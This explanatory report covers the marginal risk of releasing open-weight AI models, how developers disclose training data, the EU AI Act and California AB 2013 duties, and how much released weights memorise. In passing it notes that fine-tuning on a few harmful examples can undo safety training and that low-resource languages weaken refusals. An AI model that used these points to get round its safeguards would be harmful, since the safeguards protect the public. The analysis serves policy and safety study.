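# Training-data disclosure for open-weight AI models and the marginal risk of release

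## Open weights, training data and the meaning of marginal risk

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. The developer may publish the training data or describe it in outline, but usually keeps it secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, most publicly released models come without their training code or datasets, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name than the popular "open source".

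Governments and companies often judge a release of weights by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what the world would have faced anyway. Disclosing training data can change both how well people understand that risk and the risk itself.

### From corpus to weights

A language model is a network of small processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. Training starts from a corpus, which here means all the data a developer uses at every stage of training. Developers and data workers gather text, images, audio and code, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. For a large language model, the resulting corpus contains trillions of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes.

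In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. Developers repeat this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't yet good at answering questions. Some developers then add a middle stage of training on code, mathematics or long documents.

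Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for outputs that people prefer or that a checker confirms as correct. The model's refusals of harmful requests come mostly from these later stages, while most of its knowledge comes from pretraining. A disclosure that covers only the pretraining text therefore leaves out much of what shapes the model's behaviour. Some of the post-training data is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it, and that model's training data may be secret too.

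Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights. Fine-tuning a model for harmful uses is similarly easy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens it by accident. People who lack the skill to remove the safeguards can still misuse the model, because one competent team can remove them and repost the result for everyone else.

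### Why nobody can take a release back

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model on one's own hardware, the developer's inability to withdraw it, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate its use. Most concern about misuse comes from the last two.

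Open weights cannot be fully withdrawn after release because other people keep and share copies. Meta tried to restrict who could use its first LLaMA model in March 2023, but the weights spread anyway. Mistral AI chose to publish Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies on private disks.

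Monitoring fails for a similar reason, because a person running a model on a local machine sends nothing to the developer. Companies that host models know which ones their customers run, and a developer could arrange some oversight with them, but a determined misuser would run the model elsewhere.

Closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service, differ from open ones in degree. Users trick closed models into forbidden answers too, and some providers sell fine-tuning that can weaken safeguards. But the provider of a closed model can cut off an account or fix a fault for everyone at once. It can also release the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are out. Z.AI took advantage of this by releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and released the full weights only after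 the safety evaluations.

### Weights, data and pipeline

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into weights, data and pipeline, which a developer can open separately. The pipeline is the documentation and the code for processing data, training the model and testing it. The paper surveys models as of October 2026 and gives an example of nearly every combination of open and closed parts.

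| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zamba2 (Zyphra) |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |
| Closed | One or both open | One or both open | No notable example |

The middle column covers a wide range of disclosure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) splits "datasets" into pretraining data, evaluation data, supervised fine-tuning data and preference data, and a developer can release each on different terms. Zingg and colleagues count a model as open-data if the developer publishes a large portion of the corpus, so Nvidia's Nemotron 3 qualifies even though Nvidia lacks the rights to redistribute part of its data. They also accept a precise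 list of web addresses in place of the text, but the listed material can become unavailable over time, as the books section of RedPajama, a public dataset, has.

A project can also become less open over time. Singapore published the training data for the first version of its SEA-LION model. For version 3, the developers continued training from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, whose training data is secret, and Zingg and colleagues now class it as closed-data.

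### Marginal risk and its baselines

Expected harm is the sum, over everything that might go wrong, of how likely each outcome is multiplied by how bad it would be. Marginal risk is then a subtraction:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under a stated baseline*

Analysts usually need to start by estimating the harm that would occur without any language model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to do this from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review before estimating what the model adds. The added harm should be expressed as an absolute amount, because the same percentage increase means more harm when the baseline is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

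The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on the stated baseline. In an invented example, an index of yearly harm from some kind of misuse is 100 if the developer releases nothing, 103 if the developer offers the model only as a closed service, and 108 if the developer publishes the weights. Publishing therefore adds 8 points compared with no release and 5 compared with a closed service. If similar open-weight models are already in circulation, the index is 107 before the developer does anything, and publishing the weights raises it by 1 point to the same 108.

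| Baseline | Index under the baseline | Index with open release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| Closed release | 103 | 108 | 5 |
| Similar open models already exist | 107 | 108 | 1 |

The marginal risk is therefore 8, 5 or 1, depending on the comparison, and all three figures are valid. The first measures the model's whole contribution, the second the effect of releasing it openly instead of keeping it closed, and the third the effect of adding one more open model when some already exist. Two people can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the release is dangerous if neither has said which row they mean.

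NTIA's definition uses all three comparisons together. A risk counts as marginal in its 2024 report only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable models without them.
2. It is greater for these highly capable models than for other technology, such as search engines, or for lesser AI models, for instance those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
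3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

On a literal reading, the smallest difference governs, and in the invented example that is 1. NTIA ties the third condition mainly to policies that would restrict the release of weights, because a restriction works best on models that have not yet been released. This focus also makes evidence hard to get, since researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. NTIA conceded that proof of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the model's release.

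Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, rather than a test like NTIA's. One of their cases, sexual images of real people altered without consent, shows how the steps work.

1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Here it is individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images.
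3. Describe the existing defences, such as coordinated takedowns across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict specific people, non-experts could then use the results easily, and there were documented victims.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk. Recalling models that run on a phone is not feasible, but action against models tailored to this purpose is.
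6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already released will remain in misuse whatever safeguards future ones have.

Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk considerable. Using the same steps, they judged the risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That second judgment, from February 2024, is now dated, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown security flaws, but the method has held up better. They also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete and could not establish a marginal risk alone, though they did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

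The paper acknowledges limits to its framework. The framework does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether to release a model, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Small increments and large totals

If a regulator in the situation shown in the third row of the table approves any release with a marginal risk below 2, ten developers could in turn publish models that each add 1. All ten would pass with honest figures, and the index would rise from 107 to 117.

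The main objection to marginal risk is that each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The objection has force because the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The problem arises with the post-AI baseline. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found that they were inconsistent about which baseline applied.

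*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relates marginal risk to GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport rules. Both measure a new system against the existing state of the art, but GAMAB allows no increase in risk, while a marginal-risk test usually tolerates a small one. AI also differs from transport because a new train often replaces an old one, while earlier open-weight models all remain available after a new release.

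Another problem is that the figure of 1 assumes a misuser who already has a dangerous open model gains almost nothing from another. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption for companies that compare themselves with rivals. It holds only if bad actors know about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They rate the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They also found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline. Microsoft's framework explicitly mentions open-weight models. An open release may therefore also loosen the safeguards on closed models, an effect left out of any estimate that covers only misuse of the released weights.

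A developer's marginal risk can be small even when catastrophe is nearly certain. *marginal risk is bs*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, starts an example with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one developer does so is 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it is still 96%. Each can therefore truthfully claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points, and the three claims add up to less than a tenth of the total risk.

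NTIA says the marginal test is meant to avoid rules for open models that are stricter than the rules for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It rejects the inference that releasing an unsafe open model is wise "as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". The risks of open models and of the alternatives both need managing. In the example, a regulator can use the 1 to judge how much it would gain by blocking this release, and the 108 to judge whether there is a problem that calls for action on all such models.

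That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't tell the developer of the next model what to do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a strict rule that decisions on open-weight releases must not be based on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases. The drawback is that a developer who follows it may have to hold back a model even when doing so prevents little harm. A milder remedy is to state the baseline every time and report the total risk alongside the marginal risk.

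The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, presenting marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk" beyond that from existing models or other technologies. It adds that these estimates are complex and depend on context, and that individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, keep the concept and the warning about accumulated risk, and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release.

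*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations make no systematic comparison with a baseline. The baselines also change quickly, so an estimate of marginal risk needs a date as well as a baseline. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

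### What disclosure can change

Suppose a developer is about to publish weights and is deciding whether to publish the training corpus with them. On the invented index, an analyst who has not seen the corpus might put the yearly harm after release between 102 and 114, with 108 as the best guess. After studying the corpus, the analyst narrows the range to between 106 and 110. The best guess could also rise, say to 112, if the corpus contains something harmful. In either case, studying the corpus improves the estimate without changing the actual danger.

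The other effect shows up in the harm itself. To isolate it, hold the weights fixed and make the baseline a release of the same weights without the data:

*effect of disclosure on risk = expected harm with weights and disclosure − expected harm with weights alone*

This can be positive or negative, because different people read the same disclosure. Attackers can search it for weak points. Zingg and colleagues give the example of languages that are scarce in the safety-tuning data. Harmful requests succeed more often in these languages, and an open corpus makes the languages easier to identify. Auditors can look for faults before anyone exploits them, and regulators can check whether the developer took care to remove hazardous material. Kapoor and colleagues point to a use that relates only to the first effect. Researchers can use information about the corpus to check whether a model was trained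 on the test questions, and so whether its scores are valid.

Disclosure also changes what developers do, sometimes before any outsider has read the data. A developer that expects scrutiny may filter dangerous text out of the corpus before training, while one that fears lawsuits may leave out useful data or disclose less of what it used. Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data. All of this assumes that the published corpus is the one the developer used, which outsiders cannot easily confirm.

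Disclosure can change the risk itself, as well as the estimate of it, when somebody acts on what they have learned. For open weights, the timing matters a great deal. If an auditor finds hazardous material in the corpus a month before release, the developer can retrain the model, delay it or offer it only as a closed service. The same discovery a month after release improves the estimate just as much, but the developer cannot recall the weights and can only warn people, strengthen defences elsewhere and do better with the next model.

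## What developers disclose and what the law requires

A developer can disclose something about its training corpus by writing "we trained on publicly available text" or by posting the whole corpus for download. How much either disclosure helps someone estimate marginal risk depends on which questions they can answer with it.

### Levels of disclosure

Disclosures run roughly from broad descriptions to the data itself.

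| What the developer publishes | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|
| Broad categories, such as "web text" or "licensed data" | What kinds of material the model learned from |
| Named sources with collection dates | Whether a given website or dataset was a source, and how recent its contents could be |
| Mixture proportions | How much of the training went on each language, subject or source |
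| Filtering and cleaning methods | What the developer tried to remove, and how |
| Test overlap | Whether a test score may reflect answers that the model saw in training |
| A searchable index | Whether a particular document or phrase is in the corpus |
| The full corpus | Whatever counting, sorting or retraining can show |

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model was trained on an online archive of virology papers. Broad categories show only that the corpus contained scientific writing. A list of named sources shows whether the archive was included, and a collection date of June 2025 means that papers posted later cannot have come from that crawl. Mixture proportions show whether papers of this kind made up 3% of the training text or 0.003%. None of this shows whether a filter removed the worrying papers before training. A useful description of a filter gives the word list or classifier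 and the score at which it rejected a document, because "we removed harmful content" doesn't specify what was removed.

If a model scores well on a virology test, a figure for how much of the test appeared in the training data helps an analyst distinguish knowledge of the subject from recall of the test's answers. A searchable index of the data lets the analyst look up a paper by its title or a distinctive sentence, but it doesn't help with papers the analyst has never heard of. The analyst needs the full corpus to find those, and can then sort it by subject, or train one small model with the virology papers and another without them. The full corpus contains only what survived the filters, so anyone who wants to know what the developer removed also needs the filtering methods.

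Zingg and colleagues accept lists of web addresses as open data if they are precise enough. Such lists fall somewhere between named sources and the full corpus. A developer that says only that it kept the best tenth of a named public web archive would fail their test, because outsiders don't know which tenth it kept. Their standard also covers every stage of training, including the preference pairs and reinforcement-learning tasks, and how the developer generated any synthetic text.

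### What developers publish

Few developers publish the full training corpus. Zingg and colleagues name several models with open weights, data and pipeline: OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Apertus 1.5; EleutherAI's Pythia; and the French Lucie-7B. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium trained its national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

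NVIDIA withholds part of the Nemotron 3 corpus. An analyst can confirm that the corpus contains a dangerous document by finding it in the published part, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule the document out, because it could be in the withheld part. Zingg and colleagues explain that a developer might still publish most of its data rather than all of it so that it can train on proprietary text whose owners would never agree to publication.

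Developers of the most widely used open-weight models disclose much less about their training data. DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 all have open weights, but their training data is closed. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

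Many less well-known models, including small releases and modified copies, have no documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of the hosting site Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the page where developers usually describe a model and its data.

### Scores in the Transparency Index

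*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of companies. It scores the flagship models of thirteen companies on 100 indicators, twenty of which concern training data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired the data, including its crawlers, licences, user data, paid workers and synthetic text. Three cover how it processed the data. The other five cover the data's size, mix of languages and mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it.

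The average company earned 31% of the points for acquisition and 15% for properties, the lowest score of any topic in the index. The table converts the published percentages into points.

| Company and model | Weights | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 4 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 2 | 1 |
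| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 2 | 1 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 7 | 2 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 3 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney V7; Mistral Medium 3; xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 0 each | 0 each |

Without IBM, the averages would fall to 25% and 8%. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned their single point for properties by stating the size of the data.

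Companies that publish model weights do not necessarily disclose more about their training data. Stanford CRFM's own project summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of the lead on training data. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open models are far more influential, each scored between two and four points for data acquisition, about the same as Google, Anthropic and Amazon scored for closed models.

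A single company's disclosures can be uneven. AI21 Labs, for example, answered nearly every question about where its data came from but none about the resulting dataset. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test data.

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. They also think the wide spread of scores shows how much disclosure depends on each company's choice, and IBM shows that a company can answer every question. But Granite is a small model that IBM says cost about $10 million to build, and a company with a frontier model probably has more to lose by describing its data.

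The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but that fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour because the index team made many indicators stricter and left only nine of the hundred unchanged. Some of the decline is real, since companies withheld facts they had published a year earlier, and only seven of the 23 companies the team approached agreed to submit a report.

The index has other limits for anyone studying open weights. It includes only companies, which leaves out Ai2 and the Swiss consortium, and NVIDIA declined to take part. It covers only the five largest sources of each kind of data. The models in it were the companies' flagships in May 2025, and no later edition had appeared by the start of December 2026.

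### The EU's AI Act

The European Union now requires some disclosure. The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may count as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

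The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the four main duties. A provider must:

1. keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
2. give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
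3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have reserved their rights;
4. publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The documentation for the AI Office is more detailed than the public summary. Annex XI of the Act sets its minimum contents. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists among these the model's intended tasks, usage policies, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The annex also covers the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and curation methods such as cleaning and filtering. Officials must treat all of this information as confidential.

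#### What open-source models escape

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, which cover the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It does not have to publish the training data, so a developer can keep its entire corpus secret and still qualify. An open-weight model whose licence forbids modification would not qualify, even though anyone can download it.

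Open-source providers must still meet the duties on copyright and the public summary. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, open-source providers outside the EU are also exempt from appointing a representative there.

The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The provider must then prepare all the documentation, notify the Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these dangers.

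#### The template for the public summary

The AI Office published its template in July 2025, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how to fill it in. The template covers every stage of training, from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning, and has three parts.

The general part identifies the provider and the model. It also gives the size of the training data for each modality, such as text or images, but only as one of three very broad ranges.

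In the part on data sources, the detail required depends on the kind of source. The provider must name large public datasets. For scraped material, it must name its crawlers, describe their behaviour and the period of collection, and list the domain names that supplied the most content. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume, and small ones the top 5% or the top 1,000. The provider need only give limited information about licensed data. It must list other private datasets if they are publicly known, but can describe the rest in general terms. For synthetic data, it must name the models that generated the text if those models are on the market.

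The last part concerns processing. The provider explains how it respected copyright owners' reservations and how it removed illegal content.

Of the levels above, the template covers named sources and dates, plus a little about filtering. The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets. It also left out individual works, reasoning that the Act requires only a summary. It recommends that providers voluntarily answer copyright owners' enquiries about domains too small to be listed.

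A company that modifies another developer's model can itself become a provider. It then names the original model in its summary and describes only the data used for the modification. If the original developer has disclosed little, the summary will cover a small fraction of the modified model's training data in detail, and the rest will remain largely undisclosed.

#### Compliance and enforcement

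The duty to publish a summary of training data took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for public summaries in January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template appeared. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty, so these companies risked little by waiting.

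Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Refusing a request for information is itself an offence that carries a fine, and the Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Restricting access is less effective when people have already downloaded a model's open weights.

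The AI Office may check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but it will not search the corpus work by work for particular texts. Reports from insiders may do more than these checks to expose false summaries, and the Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with model providers to report violations.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change these data duties. The European Commission's text of Article 53, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no changes from the package. Other parts of the Act did change, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview lists a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

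### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have offered to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the law's twelve topics:

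1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the data serves the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable;
4. the types of data;
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
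9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the data;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's law exempts some security, aviation and military systems, but it has no general exemption for open-weight models and no minimum company size. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes what the system can do. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open-weight model in this way and posts the result could therefore have to publish a summary of the training data.

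AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the disclosure requirement while xAI challenges the law, so the requirement remains in force.

The first statements gave little detail. OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and said it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's statement also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Both statements fall near the top of the table of levels. Because OpenAI's statement covers all its systems together, it doesn't show how one model's data differs from another's, which would matter to someone comparing the company's open-weight models with its closed ones.

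### One developer, two summaries

An open-weight developer that serves both markets may have to write both documents, and they overlap less than one might expect.

| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped text | Crawlers, dates and the largest domains | Sources or owners, at a high level |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each modality | Number of data points, in ranges if need be |
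| Mixture proportions | Not required | Not required as such |
| Licensed data | Limited information | Whether the developer bought or licensed it |
| Personal data | Use of data from the provider's own users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market | Whether the developer used any |
| Filtering and cleaning | Respect for reserved rights; removal of illegal content | Whether the developer did any, and why |
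| Test overlap | Not required | Not required |
| Individual documents | Not required | Not required |

The EU template requires more specific facts about sources than California's law does. Readers can check whether a particular large website is on the EU domain list, even if a Californian summary never mentions that site. If a developer trained its open-weight model on a commercial model's outputs, the EU summary must also name the commercial model, while a Californian summary might only have to confirm that the developer used such data.

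California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose any data cleaning and its purpose, whereas the template focuses on copyright and illegal content. This difference matters for misuse risk, although a developer can respond to California's requirement with a single vague sentence.

### Why the data was chosen

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detailed lists would not solve the problem. A list shows what is in a dataset but gives little idea of why it is there or how anyone could contest the choice. Developers build datasets through trial and error and ad hoc decisions, but they tend to document the work afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps, leaving out the points where they could have decided differently.

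Web crawling is Orr's clearest case. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. A complete list of domains would show the resulting slant but not whether anyone intended it.

The criticism applies more to the published statements than to the laws. AB 2013 requires developers to give reasons in two places, where they must explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why they cleaned it. But the law allows high-level answers, and companies have kept their answers high-level.

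Orr is concerned mainly with bias, privacy and accountability to the people whose work is in the data. Someone estimating misuse risk also needs to know why developers included or left out data, because their reasons help to predict what the next release will contain. Suppose two developers' corpora both lack papers on dangerous viruses. One developer removed them deliberately with a tested classifier, and the other dropped them by accident because the files were badly scanned. The two current models may have equally little knowledge of these viruses, but if the second developer buys better scanning software, its next model could be trained on the papers without anyone having decided that it should. For a model that is already public, the contents of the corpus matter more than the developer's reasons.

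### Hazardous content and filters

Neither law requires a public account of hazardous material in the corpus. The EU template comes closest with its question about illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse, but hazardous material can be legal. A published paper on how a virus spreads between mammals is usually lawful, even if it would help someone cause an outbreak. A provider could complete the template honestly and describe an excellent filter for illegal images without disclosing whether the training data included virology papers.

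The list of domains is also an imperfect guide, because it ranks sites by how much text they supplied, which is a poor measure of how dangerous that text is. A large scientific archive would probably appear on the list, but a small forum where people trade instructions for making explosives probably would not.

The European Commission's explanatory notice says the summary should, among other purposes, help researchers assess a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The template's questions are much more useful to copyright owners than to researchers making those assessments. California's question about data cleaning could reveal more, because a developer that filtered its corpus for safety would have to disclose the filtering and its purpose. But the developer would not have to say what the filter looked for, how well it worked or what it missed.

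The Transparency Index has a similar gap, since none of its twenty data indicators directly covers hazardous content. Three of its indicators cover what methods a company used to process its data, for what purpose and how, so a thorough answer would disclose any safety filter.

The AI Office can learn more about data filtering than the public can, because it can request documentation that covers it. Providers of systemic-risk models must also address dangers such as biological misuse, and a provider that relies on filtering for this would have reason to tell the Office. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for harm therefore have the strongest duties, whether the weights are open or closed.

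The exemption does cover a large group of models, because providers of open-source models that fall short of systemic risk need not prepare the documentation on filtering. If the AI Office later became worried about one of these models, it could question the provider, but the provider might have no record of the filters, and the weights would already have been released. The only account of safety filtering that either law requires in advance for such a model may be the line about cleaning in its Californian summary.

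## What released weights reveal about their training data

When a developer publishes a model's weights but says little about its training data, outsiders can try to infer the data from the weights. This works surprisingly well for some famous books and for fine-tuning data. It hardly works for an ordinary web page that appeared once in pretraining, mainly because a model is far too small to store its whole corpus.

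### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage through compression. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and the higher the probability, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. They compare the model with a reference model that captures the general patterns of the language:

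*bits memorised = bits needed with the reference model alone − bits needed with both models*

If a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with both models, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. The measure uses this difference because a model can produce a correct text without having stored it. For instance, a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it.

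One experiment measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. Random data has no patterns to learn, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode it must come from memorisation. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is a single weight). Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

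For a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for the smaller Llama 3 model, the arithmetic is:

*8 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes*

*28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token*

A passage of fifty tokens therefore gets about a tenth of a bit on average, less than it takes to record one coin toss. If ordinary text needs 3 bits per token after good compression, the model could store about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the corpus, and only if it stored nothing else.

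The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from made-up facts instead of random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in models that memorised random labels. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most 20 million weights, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation. But even if the true capacity were ten times higher, the average would be only 0.02 bits per token.

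Memorisation must therefore be very uneven. Training lowers a model's prediction error over the whole corpus, so storing a licence notice that appears a million times helps far more than storing a passage that appears once. General patterns already predict most of an ordinary sentence, so little of it needs to be stored, but they don't help with an odd name or a string of digits. Distinctive text that occurs in many copies is therefore the most likely to be memorised verbatim.

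The experiments on real text fit this account. When Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates and used a large enough dataset, their models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The training passages they still reproduced were ones they could predict without having memorized them.

### Extraction as a probability

The usual test for memorisation splits a known training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether it produces the exact suffix. Many tests take the most probable token at every step, so each passage either passes or fails.

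*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a test can miss memorised text. In one example, the output of the open model Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The correct next token was the model's second most likely, so the output diverged from the original text and the test recorded a failure. But when the model sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as most chatbots do, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so someone who prompted it six or seven times would probably have seen it.

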